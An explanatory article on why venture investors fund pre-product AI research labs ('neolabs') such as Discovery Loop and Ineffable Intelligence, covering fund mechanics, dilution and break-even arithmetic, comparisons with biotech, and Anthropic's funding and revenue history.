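# Why investors fund frontier AI labs before they have a product or a moat

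## AI labs with no product, and how venture capital pays for them

A neolab is a startup that raises large sums for AI research before it has a product. Its founders are usually researchers from leading AI companies or universities. Since 2024, venture capital firms, technology companies, sovereign wealth funds and rich individuals have invested tens of billions of dollars in neolabs. Most neolabs have no revenue yet, but investors value many of them at billions of dollars.

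Discovery Loop is a recent example. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, started it in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, who had also spent long careers at Google. On 2 December, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that the company had raised $1.2 billion in its seed round, a startup's first substantial fundraising. The venture firms Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round. Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also invested, as did more than 200 individuals, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

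Discovery Loop employed 43 people when it announced the round, which came to about $28 million per employee. The team had built its own software for storing files, tracking code and scheduling work on computer clusters. It had also run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which AI agents try out changes to the company's models and infrastructure. Dean said the team's output per person was at least ten times what he had seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he did not name. A small group of companies had seen early results. The company wants to start with machine learning, chip design, materials and pharmaceuticals, fields where it can test ideas digitally, according to EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026). Dean announced no product for sale, no revenue and no valuation. Commercial plans "remain undefined", according to *Jeff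 Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) from HedgeCo Insights, an investment news site.

The investors therefore bought shares in a team and a research plan. Some backers of similar labs describe their investments this way. *Better Wings*, by the venture firm GV, explains why GV co-led the first funding of Flapping Airplanes, a lab founded by the brothers Ben and Asher Spector. GV praises the founders and calls the deal an "anti-consensus bet" that the next advance in AI will come from a new approach rather than a bigger computing cluster.

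### How a venture fund works

Most of the money a venture firm invests belongs to other people. According to NVCA's *2026 Yearbook* (2026), the annual survey by the US venture industry's trade association, the usual fund is a ten-year partnership, which the firm can extend by a year or two. The capital comes from limited partners (pension funds, university endowments, sovereign wealth funds and wealthy families), who take no part in day-to-day decisions. The venture firm, as general partner, picks the companies and calls in the promised money in stages, typically over the first three to five years.

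The firm earns money in two ways. It charges a yearly management fee, typically 2% of the capital the limited partners have committed, so a $1 billion fund brings in $20 million a year however its investments perform. It also keeps a share of the profit, called carried interest. This is usually 20%, taken once the limited partners have received their capital back plus a minimum return, often 8% a year. In NVCA's example, a fund turns $100 million into $300 million. The firm gets about $40 million of the $200 million profit, and the limited partners receive about $260 million.

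Startups raise money in rounds, starting with seed and continuing through Series A, Series B and so on. Several investors normally share a round. The lead investor negotiates the terms, sets the price and usually takes a board seat, and the others invest on the same terms. The pre-money valuation is the price investors put on the company just before the new money goes in, and the post-money valuation is that price plus the new money. An investor's stake is the amount invested divided by the post-money valuation.

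If a startup raises $10 million at a pre-money valuation of $40 million, its post-money valuation is $50 million, and the new investors own 10/50, or 20%. If it later raises $50 million at a pre-money valuation of $200 million, the second group of investors owns 50/250, again 20%, and every earlier shareholder's stake shrinks by a fifth, which is called dilution. The first group's stake falls from 20% to 16%, but on paper it is now worth 16% of $250 million, or $40 million, four times what the group paid.

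A paper gain becomes cash only at an exit, when another company buys the startup, the startup lists on a stock exchange, or the investor sells its shares to someone else. If a buyer pays $500 million for the company in the example, the first group receives $80 million, leaving aside the special rights that investors' shares often carry. US venture-backed companies that listed in 2025 did so a median of 7.85 years after their first venture funding, the longest median in NVCA's data.

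Neolabs are hard to fit into this timetable. In *The Neolab Wild West*, Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues (2026), investors at the venture firm NEA, which backs several of these labs, tell readers to expect to wait five to seven years for any commercial signal. That is more than half the life of an ordinary fund, and the investor can't start looking for a buyer until the wait is over.

The sums are also much larger than in an ordinary venture round. Seed rounds used to run from $1 million to $3 million, and in 2025 the median pre-money valuation of a US company at the seed stage was $16 million. Discovery Loop's investors put in 75 times that median valuation. In September, Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* ("When valuation becomes a recruiting tool", 2026) reported that Discovery Loop planned to raise $1 billion at a valuation of about $10 billion. That would have bought 10% of the company if the valuation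 was post-money, and about 9% if it was pre-money. The final round was larger, but the company has not published its price, so the investors' share is unknown.

Few venture funds could pay for a large AI round alone. The median US fund raised in 2025 held $26 million, and NVCA puts the largest on record at $4.6 billion. Large AI rounds therefore draw on hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds and corporations that invest directly in startups. These investors took part in about 30% of US venture deals in 2025, but those deals accounted for 83% of the money invested. AI companies received 65% of the year's $320 billion in venture investment.

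### Moats and neolabs

The investor Warren Buffett popularised the word "moat" for a lasting advantage that stops competitors from taking a company's customers or profits. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Billion-Dollar AI Unicorns With No Revenue or Products* (2026) illustrates the idea with the cost of building another Apple or another Bank of America. According to the article, the neolabs have no such barrier. Their main asset is a group of experts, and if a field has enough of them, several labs can form and compete for the same market.

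Investors in the labs admit the difficulty. Joshi and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have reproduced every major change in model design of the past three years, so a lab that makes a discovery may have little time to profit from it. The same investors still think that specialised labs can build moats. A lab could assemble data that nobody else can get, for instance on protein structures. It could own the environment in which its model attempts tasks, so that each attempt yields new training data, or the apparatus that checks the model's answers, such as equipment that measures whether a molecule binds to its target. NEA has invested in labs of this kind, so it has an interest in the argument. A lab might build these advantages over several years, but a three-month-old lab has not had time to do so.

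Stephanie Palazzolo's *Why Nvidia Keeps Backing Would-Be Competitors to OpenAI* used the newer word "neolab" for a new group of research-focused labs that investors were rushing to fund. Radical Ventures, whose partners Rosenberg and Kotite published *The Rise of the NeoLab* in 2026, defines a neolab as "a startup focused on long-term technical breakthroughs", typically with founders from leading industrial or academic groups. While an ordinary AI startup builds a product on someone else's model, a neolab trains its own models, usually to test one idea about what current systems lack, and expects products to follow if the idea works. Some neolabs build "world models", which predict the next state of an environment rather than the next piece of text, as a language model does. Others want to build models that keep learning after their training ends.

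### From OpenAI to the wave of 2026

AI labs with no product existed before people called them neolabs. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and a small group of researchers founded OpenAI in 2015, and it had no consumer product until it released ChatGPT seven years later, in late 2022. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Both companies now earn tens of billions of dollars a year, and neolab founders and their backers often cite them as proof that a new team can reach the front of the field.

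After ChatGPT, many investors thought it was too late to start a new frontier lab. Training a leading model seemed to cost more than a startup could raise, a handful of companies employed most of the best researchers, and the large cloud providers had already chosen partners (Microsoft chose OpenAI, and Amazon chose Anthropic). Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI, changed their minds. He announced it in June 2024 with the single goal of building safe superintelligence and no plan to sell anything before then. The company raised $1 billion within four months. Less than a year later, investors valued it at $32 billion, though it still had no public roadmap.

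Thinking Machines Lab followed in 2025 under Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before releasing a product. LeCun left Meta to start AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation. In October 2026, Flapping Airplanes, then less than a year old, raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation, four times its value in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). In November, a group of Stanford professors launched Noeri with $110 million (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*). Discovery Loop's round came about two weeks later.

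According to Radical Ventures, OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT, and neolabs have raised roughly seven times as much within a single year. Radical co-led Discovery Loop's round and owns shares in many other labs, so it benefits when investors see the field as important. Still, its account of how quickly the money arrived is consistent with the rounds the companies have announced.

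### How large the wave is

Published counts range from 12 labs to 119. The shortest list comes from computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who wrote in GeekWire about labs worth more than $1 billion that sell nothing. The longest comes from Leonis Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm whose report Sina Tech carried in Chinese. Counts by Radical Ventures and NEA fall in between.

| Who counted | Date | Labs | Money raised | Combined valuation | What the count covers |
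|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni, in GeekWire | 2026 | 12 | about $30 billion | about $127 billion | Labs worth over $1 billion with no product on general sale |
| Radical Ventures | 2026 | 40+ | over $40 billion since 2024 | not given | Researcher-led labs, without OpenAI, Anthropic and the other frontier labs |
| Joshi and colleagues | June 2026 | 86 | not given | $1.68 trillion | AI research labs generally, with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI |
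| Leonis Capital, in Sina Tech | September 2026 | 119 | $94.3 billion since 2024 | not given | Also robotics, drug discovery, Chinese labs and Mistral |

The sources disagree mostly about which companies belong in the category. Leonis includes makers of humanoid robots and the French company Mistral, which would fail Etzioni's test because it has annual revenue of about $400 million. Joshi and colleagues include OpenAI and Anthropic, and such general-purpose labs account for 93.6% of their $1.68 trillion total. The remaining companies account for about $108 billion. The sources disagree even about Safe Superintelligence, which Radical treats as the lab that began the wave and Joshi and colleagues group with OpenAI.

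A few very large labs also dominate the smaller totals. Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded, raised $16.2 billion, more than half of all the money on Etzioni's list. The NEA and Leonis counts predate Flapping Airplanes' October round and Discovery Loop's December round. Investors have paid about $30 billion into Etzioni's twelve labs, while the $127 billion in the other money column is the labs' combined valuation. That valuation assumes all of a lab's shares are worth the price investors paid for a small part of the company in its latest round.

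### Prices without the usual evidence

Investors are paying for AI labs that they cannot judge in their usual way. Joshi and colleagues write that venture capital "has traditionally focused on revenue scale and growth" in large rounds. A software startup can often find its first customers with a few million dollars. Within months, its investors can see its revenue growth, customer retention and margins, and they reprice the company on those figures. Biotech companies go years without sales, but clinical trials give their investors a fixed series of tests between funding rounds. By contrast, only 16 of the 119 neolabs in the Leonis count disclose any revenue, and the technical milestones of the rest are mostly private and hard to compare. Yet even the lowest valuation on Etzioni's list, $3.5 billion for AMI Labs, is about 200 times that of the median American seed-stage startup.

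## How one winner can pay for many failed labs

An investor who thinks a lab will probably fail can still have a good reason to buy its shares. If one success would return a hundred times the investment, the investor can lose everything on dozens of other labs and still make a profit. Whether this reasoning justifies the prices of neolabs depends on how likely a success is, how large it would be, and how much of the company the investor would still own by then.

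### What a single lab has to become

David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, started Ineffable Intelligence with several colleagues in 2025. The lab raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to Etzioni's list in GeekWire. If that is the post-money valuation, an investor who put in $51 million received 1% of the company. Later rounds will probably dilute that stake. Suppose it has fallen to 0.5% when the company goes public at a value of $1 trillion. The stake is then worth $5 billion, about 98 times what the investor paid.

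The size of the investment drops out of the calculation, so the result is the same for everyone who bought at that price:

return multiple = retention × exit value ÷ entry valuation

Retention is the fraction of the original stake left after later funding rounds, here 50%. The exit value is the value of the whole company when the investor sells, and the entry valuation is the post-money valuation at which the investor bought. For Ineffable, the return is 0.5 × $1,000 billion ÷ $5.1 billion, or about 98 times the investment.

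An investor would keep about 50% of its original stake after three more rounds in which the company sells 20% of itself each time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The forecasting company FutureSearch expects Ineffable to have raised a total of $4.5 billion by the end of 2028, with a range from $1.1 billion to $15 billion. If new investors supplied the extra $3.4 billion at today's price, existing shareholders would keep 60% of their stakes. If the total reached $15 billion at the same price, they would keep only 27%. They would keep more if the price rose, and less if the company held further rounds after 2028.

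The investor then has to allow for failure. If a failed lab pays nothing, the expected return is the return multiple times the probability of success. Setting this equal to the return the investor requires gives the lowest acceptable odds:

break-even probability = required multiple ÷ return multiple

An investor who wants to triple the money on average needs odds of about 3% (3 ÷ 98). Tripling is a reasonable goal for a venture fund. In the NVCA example, a fund that tripled its capital paid its limited partners 2.6 times what they had put in, or about 10% a year if the fund holds the money for a full ten years.

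The table gives the odds that Ineffable's investors need for an expected return of three times their money, under different assumptions.

| Exit value | 80% retention | 50% retention | 25% retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 19% | 31% | 61% |
| $300 billion | 6% | 10% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 2% | 3% | 6% |

At 50% retention, a sale at $100 billion would pay Ineffable's investors only about ten times their money. They would need nearly a one-in-three chance of such a sale to break even, and it would be an extraordinary result for almost any startup. The case for the price therefore depends mainly on outcomes of several hundred billion dollars or more. If a failed lab returned half the investment, perhaps because a larger company hired the team, the break-even odds in the trillion-dollar case would fall only from 3.1% to 2.6%.

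The formula also leaves out time. Tripling the money in five years is a return of 25% a year, while tripling it in ten is 12%. FutureSearch's central estimate is that Ineffable will have a frontier model in October 2036.

### All the bets at once

Investors are making similar bets on many labs, and together these bets require much more optimism than a 3% chance for one lab. With the same trillion-dollar exit and 50% retention, Thinking Machines, valued at $12 billion, needs a 7% chance. Safe Superintelligence, at $32 billion, needs 19%, and Project Prometheus, at $38 billion, needs 23%. The required probabilities for the twelve labs on Etzioni's list sum to 0.76. For trillion-dollar exits alone to triple the money invested in the group, investors would have to expect about three such exits from every four groups like this one.

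The calculation can also be done without probabilities. Suppose all neolabs together are worth $300 billion, a round number well above the $127 billion for Etzioni's twelve. An investor who buys 1% of every lab pays $3 billion and wants $9 billion back. Dilution reduces the 1% to 0.5%, so the labs' exits have to total $1.8 trillion. That is slightly more than NEA's $1.68 trillion total for all AI research labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

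Etzioni reaches $1.3 trillion by a different route. He starts from the tenfold return that early-stage investors aim for, assumes that one winner has to make up for the other eleven labs, and multiplies the group's $127 billion by ten. He leaves out dilution. If dilution halved the investors' stakes, a tenfold return would take $2.5 trillion. But tenfold is a very demanding target for a whole portfolio, since investors usually set it for single deals, knowing that most will miss it. If a threefold return is enough, the twelve labs need exits of about $760 billion after the same dilution. So $1.3 trillion is a fair order of magnitude, but only because leaving out dilution partly offsets the high return target.

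Most funds don't buy equal percentages of every lab. If a fund invests the same amount in each of the twelve labs and only one succeeds, the winner has to return 36 times the investment in it for the fund to triple its money. The valuation the winner must reach then depends on its valuation when the fund invested. If the fund keeps half of its original percentage stake after dilution, AMI Labs, which has the lowest valuation on the list, would have to reach about $250 billion, and Project Prometheus $2.7 trillion.

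A fund also has to own the winner. If each lab has an independent 3% chance of success, a fund with ten labs has a 26% chance of holding at least one success, and it would need about 76 labs to raise that to 90%. In *Is It a Bubble?*, Marks (2025) quotes Bob O'Leary, his colleague at the investment firm Oaktree, who thinks shares are the right way to invest in a market where the winner takes most of the profit, because the gain on the winner more than covers the losses on the rest. However, the investor has to identify the group of companies from which the winner will come. Early investors in internet search and social media could have bought Lycos and MySpace and still missed Google and Facebook, which emerged later. Etzioni's list already lacks Discovery Loop and Flapping Airplanes.

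### The same success at two prices

The Leonis report in Sina Tech compares two labs that both end up worth $100 billion. One is a superintelligence lab valued at $32 billion today, which needs another $15 billion before it can sell anything. Someone who invests now would make about 2.5 times their money, and a tenfold return would require an exit of nearly $400 billion. The other lab is valued at $1 billion and needs only $300 million more, so its investors would make about 87 times their money.

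Without dilution, the $32 billion lab would return 3.1 times the investment, so the 2.5-times return implies that investors keep about 80% of their original stake. The $1 billion lab would return 100 times, so the 87-times return implies they keep 87%. Both percentages are consistent with later investors paying twice today's valuation. If later investors paid only today's valuation, the returns would fall to about 2.1 and 77 times. At the 50% retention in the Ineffable example, they would be 1.6 and 50 times.

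Even on Leonis's figures, an investor in the $32 billion lab would get back only 2.5 times the money from a $100 billion exit, however certain that exit is. The smaller lab offers the same expected return if its chance of reaching $100 billion is just 2.9%. The more expensive lab may well have better odds, because its price partly reflects its founders' record and its access to money. But its odds would have to be about 35 times better to make up for the difference in price.

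Leonis concludes that the more capital a research programme consumes before it earns anything, the fewer outcomes can give its investors a venture-style return. By its count, 90% of disclosed neolab funding is in research that is expensive to validate, and only 8% is in labs that can test their ideas cheaply and sell the results quickly. Leonis is a venture firm and has an interest in showing that ordinary venture investing still works for the cheaper labs, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that interest. Its conclusion also has historical support. Railways changed whole economies while repeatedly destroying their investors' capital. Cars were perhaps the most important invention of the early twentieth century, yet Marks cites Warren Buffett's remark that only three of some 2,000 American car companies survived.

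### How skewed venture returns are

A portfolio of this kind depends on a few enormous successes. *The risk and return of venture capital* (Cochrane, 2005) covers 16,613 financing rounds at 7,765 companies between 1987 and June 2000. About 21% of the rounds led to a stock-market listing and 20% to an acquisition. In 9%, the company went out of business, and most of the others were still private when the data ended.

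Among the investments that ended in a listing or an acquisition, the average gain was 698%, with a standard deviation of 3,282%. A few very large gains pulled up the average, and most investors in these companies did far less well. In an earlier version of the paper, summarised by the American non-profit SSTI, 15% of such deals lost money and the most likely gain was about 25%.

The 698% is also a poor guide to what an investor could have expected at the start. Outsiders see a startup's value only when it lists, finds a buyer or raises more money, and startups do these things more often after they have grown. Cochrane gives an extreme example. If every company listed at the moment its value had grown tenfold, the records would contain nothing but tenfold returns, whatever happened to the companies that never got there. He corrected for this by using the speed at which companies listed, sold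 or failed to estimate the returns on all investments, including those without a recorded price. His corrected average was 59% a year. (The 698% is the total gain up to the exit, so part of the drop comes from the change to a yearly rate.)

Cochrane's estimate of the average logarithmic return, which is closer to what a typical investment earns, was only 15% a year, almost the same as the S&P 500 index of large American companies over the period. The gap between 15% and 59% comes from the skew in returns. When logarithmic returns follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average investment grows by a factor of e^(μ + σ²/2). If μ is zero and σ is 100%, half of all investments lose money, but the average gain is still 65%. Cochrane estimated a yearly σ of 89% for venture investments, compared with about 15% for the S&P 500.

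These results support the logic of venture investing, but they apply only partly to neolabs. Cochrane found that the average return fell from 71% a year for a company's first round to 51% for its fourth, while the chance that the company would eventually go public rose from 17% to 31%. Investors in later rounds accepted lower returns because the companies were more mature. Neolab investors often pay a late-stage price for a company that has just started.

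The averages also overstate what most investors earn. Cochrane measured returns before venture firms took their fees and profit shares, and he cites research by Kaplan and Schoar in which the average venture fund earned about the same as the S&P 500. Profits are concentrated among investors as well as among companies. In *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, Jackson and Strebulaev (2026) studied the careers of 100,000 venture capitalists and found that 5% of them generated 90% of investment profits. Fewer than 40% of those who had made any investment ever had a success. Part of the advantage seems to come from access. Investors who narrowly made the Forbes Midas List, a ranking of top venture capitalists, got into more of the highly valued startups afterwards. Investors who can't get into the best deals therefore shouldn't expect to earn the average return.

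### Why uncertainty can raise a fair price

Compound growth can justify paying more for a company when investors know less about it. The company can multiply its value many times, while its shareholders can lose no more than they put in. Suppose investors are sure that a company will neither grow nor shrink over ten years. Each $1 of its value today will still be $1 at the end. Now suppose they think it equally likely to grow by 20% a year or shrink by 20% a year. The average growth rate is still zero, but each $1 becomes either $6.19 or $0.11, an average of $3.15.

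A young lab with an untested idea has an unusually wide range of possible growth rates, so a high price doesn't prove that its investors are irrational. But some kinds of uncertainty lower the fair price. If investors start to worry that rivals will copy the lab's discovery, bad outcomes become more likely and the good ones don't improve.

Investors may also want extra return for bearing the risk. In Cochrane's data, movements in the overall stock market explained less than a tenth of the variation in returns on individual venture investments, so an investor with many holdings could have diversified away most of the risk. The risk of investing in neolabs is probably harder to diversify away, because they rely on similar chips, compete for many of the same researchers, and would all be hurt at once by a general loss of confidence in AI.

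Being able to stop early also makes a research programme more valuable to investors. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of giving its investors shares worth $15 billion. If they have to pay everything at the start, they lose $250 million on average, because 5% of $15 billion is only $750 million. Now suppose the first $100 million pays for an experiment that shows whether the method works, and that there is a 20% chance it does. The investors stop if the method fails, and otherwise spend the remaining $900 million for a 25% chance of the $15 billion. The overall chance of success is still 5%, but the average cost falls to $280 million, so the average loss of $250 million becomes an average gain of $470 million.

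Economists call this right to continue or stop a real option. *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (Kurz, Stricker and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard valuation method, which adds up a company's forecast cash flows and discounts the later ones, gives this right no value. The paper proposes estimating the probability and value of each milestone separately, then adding the result to the ordinary forecast. It applies the method to one energy-software company as a demonstration, so there is no evidence yet that the method predicts what AI companies turn out to be worth.

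The option is worth much only if the early stage is cheap, investors learn something from it, and they can invest again at a price that doesn't absorb the whole gain. Neolabs often don't meet these conditions. Ineffable's backers put in $1.1 billion before they could see a product. Still, that is only about a quarter of what FutureSearch forecasts Ineffable will have raised by the end of 2028, and investors can decline to supply the rest.

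### The comparison with biotech

Etzioni considers biotech the closest parallel to the neolabs. He notes that fewer than 10% of drugs that have yet to enter human trials reach the market, and that developing one takes about a decade and $1 billion. He cites a Bentley University study as evidence that a few winners in such a portfolio can make up for the losses on the rest. The companies studied created more than $100 billion for shareholders despite a failure rate above 50%.

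*Comparing long-term value creation after biotech and non-biotech IPOs, 1997–2016* (Cleary, McNamee and colleagues, 2021) covers 319 drug developers that listed on Nasdaq over those twenty years, each paired with a company from another industry that listed at almost the same time. By the end, 54% of the biotechs had a lower market value than on their first day of trading. This is the "failure rate" in Etzioni's summary, and it is much milder than the total loss he expects from most neolabs. Only 3.1% of the biotechs went bankrupt or into liquidation, while other companies bought 29.5% of them.

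Shareholder value, which includes dividends and share buybacks, rose by $132 billion, to about twice its starting level. Cleary and colleagues also took the companies' final market value and subtracted the capital they had raised, net of what they had returned to shareholders. By that measure, the biotechs created $93 billion and the paired companies $411 billion. So biotech paid off overall, but it created much less value per dollar of capital than other young companies did.

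The study begins on the day a company lists, so it leaves out startups that failed while still private. Drug developers also spread their risk, while a neolab usually depends on one research idea. Most of the 319 companies worked on several products, and some had a drug in late-stage trials when they listed. Cleary and colleagues put the chance that a company would contribute to at least one approved drug at 52%, far above the odds for any single drug.

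Prices differ even more. The 319 biotechs were worth a total of $122 billion in 2016 dollars on their first days of trading, while Etzioni's twelve labs are together worth $127 billion. The median biotech raised $392 million over its recorded life, but the twelve labs have already raised an average of about $2.5 billion.

*Translational Science by Public Biotechnology Companies in the IPO “Class of 2000”* (McNamee and Ledley, 2013) examined biotechs that listed in 2000, all of them well funded and working at the leading edge of biology. The companies with the least mature technology had the highest valuations, but over the next decade they developed no products from that technology and created less capital growth than companies that had started with more mature science. This is a warning for investors in AI labs, though one group of companies from a boom year isn't enough to predict what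 will happen to those labs.

Neolabs also have advantages over biotechs. By Etzioni's account, OpenAI went from no revenue to more than $10 billion in the three years after it released ChatGPT, and no biotech has grown like that. At the end of 2016, only four of the 319 companies in the Bentley study had annual revenue above $1 billion. A successful AI model doesn't need years of clinical trials before customers can use it, and one model can serve many industries. Neolab investors are relying on that larger and faster success to make up for weaker protection, since rivals can often reproduce an AI lab's discovery, whereas a drug company normally has patents on its product.

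Biotech investors also release money in stages as scientific results come in, so they can stop early. Etzioni points out that neolab investors tend to supply one large round based on the founders' records, and he expects them to be disappointed because of this mismatch.

### Marks's lottery tickets

Howard Marks, Oaktree's co-founder, calls the reasoning behind these bets "lottery-ticket thinking", in which the dream of an enormous payoff makes people feel they have to take part in a venture that will almost certainly fail. His example is Etched, an AI chip startup that raised $120 million in 2024. If Etched had a 0.1% chance of becoming worth $1 trillion, the expected value would be $1 billion, more than eight times the money raised. Nobody can show that the chance is smaller than 0.1%, so staying out is hard to justify.

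To keep the example simple, Marks assumes that the $120 million bought the whole company. More realistically, the money might have bought 20% of Etched, and later rounds might have halved that stake. The investors would then own 10% of a trillion-dollar company, or $100 billion. A 0.1% chance of that is worth $100 million, less than the $120 million they paid.

A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $1,000 is worth $10 on average, so buying many of them at $5 each is a good investment, even though nearly all will lose. Marks writes that there is "nothing wrong with calculating expected values this way" and that leading venture capitalists do it every day to great effect. But he objects to the numbers they use. The payoffs and probabilities have to be reasonable, and he thinks the prospect of a trillion dollars stops people from checking whether they are.

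Unlike lottery players, investors in a neolab have to guess the odds, and a small error can turn a large expected gain into a loss. At a price of $5.1 billion, with 50% retention and a possible exit of $1 trillion, an investor who gives Ineffable a 5% chance of success expects to get back almost five times the investment. If the true chance is 1%, the expected return is slightly less than the investor paid. OpenAI and Anthropic are the main precedents for a new lab growing that large, and two successes are too few to tell whether the chance is 1% or 5%.

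## The belief that another breakout lab will emerge

Radical Ventures calls OpenAI and Anthropic "existence proofs" that a new team can reach the front. Regret at having missed them aside, the argument that investors build on them has three premises:

1. Small new teams have reached the front of AI before.
2. The companies now at the front have no secure moat.
3. The next big advance may need a method that those companies neglect.

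If all three premises are true, some new lab will probably break through, and an investor with shares in enough labs may have shares in that one. None of the premises is about a particular lab's results, so the argument applies equally well to a lab with no results.

### Menlo's investment in Anthropic

The venture firm Menlo Ventures first invested in Anthropic in 2023, at a valuation of more than $4 billion. Anthropic was about two years old and had no revenue and no product on the market. Matt Murphy, the Menlo partner behind the deal, described the investment on the podcast *The Peel* in October 2026. A Chinese version appears in 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 早期投资人深度访谈* (2026) ("In-depth interview with an early Anthropic investor").

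Menlo's partners didn't know which of their funds should invest in Anthropic. The price was too high for the early-stage fund, since even a doubling would barely change the fund's return. The growth fund normally required a product and revenue. A tenfold gain would have required Anthropic to be worth more than $40 billion, which Murphy said sounded crazy at the time. The partners went ahead because they thought Anthropic was at least the second-best company in its field, its models scored well on benchmarks, and the market was very large. They joined the round without leading it, mainly so they could lead the next one.

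That next round valued Anthropic at about $18 billion. Menlo's main fund held $750 million and could spare at most $100 million, so Murphy set out to raise a special fund of more than $500 million, the first in the firm's 50 years. Anthropic agreed on condition that Menlo showed its limited partners no financial forecasts. Murphy had a few pages of public product information and the previous year's revenue. Several large state pension funds told him they couldn't responsibly invest on that basis, and for 30 to 45 days he feared the effort would fail. Three institutions eventually invested. At the price of Anthropic's last private round, each had made well over $1 billion.

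Menlo had much better evidence the second time, because Amazon and Google had both become Anthropic's partners and customers were paying. Murphy recalled revenue of about $85 million by the end of 2023. This was probably a run-rate figure, because Anthropic's stock-market filing shows less than half that amount for the year. Parekh's *AI* (2026) gives the annual figures from the filing, and AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) adds the first nine months of 2026.

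| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Compared with the same period a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | – |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9 times |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 12 times |
| January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | 13 times |

Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). An investor who bought in at a valuation of a little over $4 billion and whose stake was later diluted by half would have made roughly 180 times the investment. For an investor buying at today's prices to get the same return with the same dilution, Ineffable Intelligence would have to reach about $1.8 trillion, or Safe Superintelligence about $11.5 trillion. So an investor who correctly predicts another Anthropic could still earn far less than Menlo did.

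### What the two precedents have in common with a neolab

Anthropic shows that a new team can catch up, but it did so using OpenAI's own method. Its founders had worked at OpenAI and shared its conviction that larger neural networks trained on more data would keep getting better. OpenAI had committed to that approach years earlier, when few people believed in it. Most neolabs are also trying something unproven, so OpenAI is the closer precedent for them, and it took seven years to release a consumer product.

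Anthropic also benefited from well-timed partnerships. By Murphy's account, its founders didn't expect to sell mainly to companies. OpenAI already dominated the consumer market, so Anthropic partnered with Amazon and Google, which supplied computing power and sold its models to their own cloud customers. Amazon and Google are still Anthropic's largest shareholders and largest sources of revenue, according to PitchBook (2026). A lab starting today can't easily form similar partnerships because most large cloud providers already have a partner.

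Two later entrants show that a new lab could still break through after ChatGPT. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by mid-2024 it was one of five "finalists" in the AI race, alongside Google, Meta, Microsoft–OpenAI and Amazon–Anthropic, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*. xAI has since become part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. The combined business, SpaceXAI, still develops its own Grok models, but its rival Anthropic is now also a large customer. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) lists SpaceXAI among the suppliers from which Anthropic has agreed to buy computing power.

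The hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in China, also in 2023. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that reasons step by step before answering, only about four months after OpenAI introduced its first such model. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, and Chinese labs now make the best open-weight models, though these are some months behind the leading American models.

Neither xAI nor DeepSeek is a good guide to what a venture investor can expect. Musk could draw on a personal fortune and a social network with hundreds of millions of users. DeepSeek started with money from Liang's hedge fund, so it didn't have to promise venture investors a return. The two labs are evidence that a new team can build a strong model quickly, but building a company worth a trillion dollars is harder.

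### Whether the leaders have a moat

The best-known argument that AI labs have no moat is "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", an internal Google memo that leaked in May 2023. The researcher who wrote it had watched hobbyists and academics make rapid progress with very little money by adapting Meta's LLaMA model, whose weights had leaked two months earlier. He expected customers not to pay for a restricted model once free ones were about as good.

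He was largely right about the technology. Joshi and colleagues write that open-weight models are closing the gap with a fraction of the computing power the leaders used to get ahead. One reason is distillation, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers, often with its reasoning, and trains a cheaper model to imitate them. A company that sells access to its best model therefore also sells material that rivals can learn from. Radical Ventures lists distillation and open-weight models among the main risks to neolabs.

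He was mostly wrong about the customers, who paid Anthropic $33.2 billion in nine months even though free models were available. Murphy says this is because developers start a new application with the strongest model they can get, and look for savings only once it has grown. He guesses that open-weight models may end up with 20% to 30% of the market. His firm owns Anthropic shares, so he has a reason to play down the threat, but Anthropic's sales so far support him.

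Anthropic's sales depend on very recent models. More than 80% of its current revenue comes from models at most six months old, according to Azhar's *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (2026). Customers are also free to leave. Usage-based sales supplied 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and much of the company's revenue has no long-term commitment, according to Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026). Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and many of the largest have no long-term contract, according to 金融界's *Anthropic IPO招股书曝光 2025财年营收达45.9亿美元* (2026) ("Anthropic's IPO prospectus revealed: 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion").

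A lead can shrink quickly, as Anthropic's did in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, but grew by less than half in the third, to $17 billion. Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that growth slowed partly because customers disliked several of Anthropic's new models while OpenAI's had improved. Anthropic also returned to an operating loss, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

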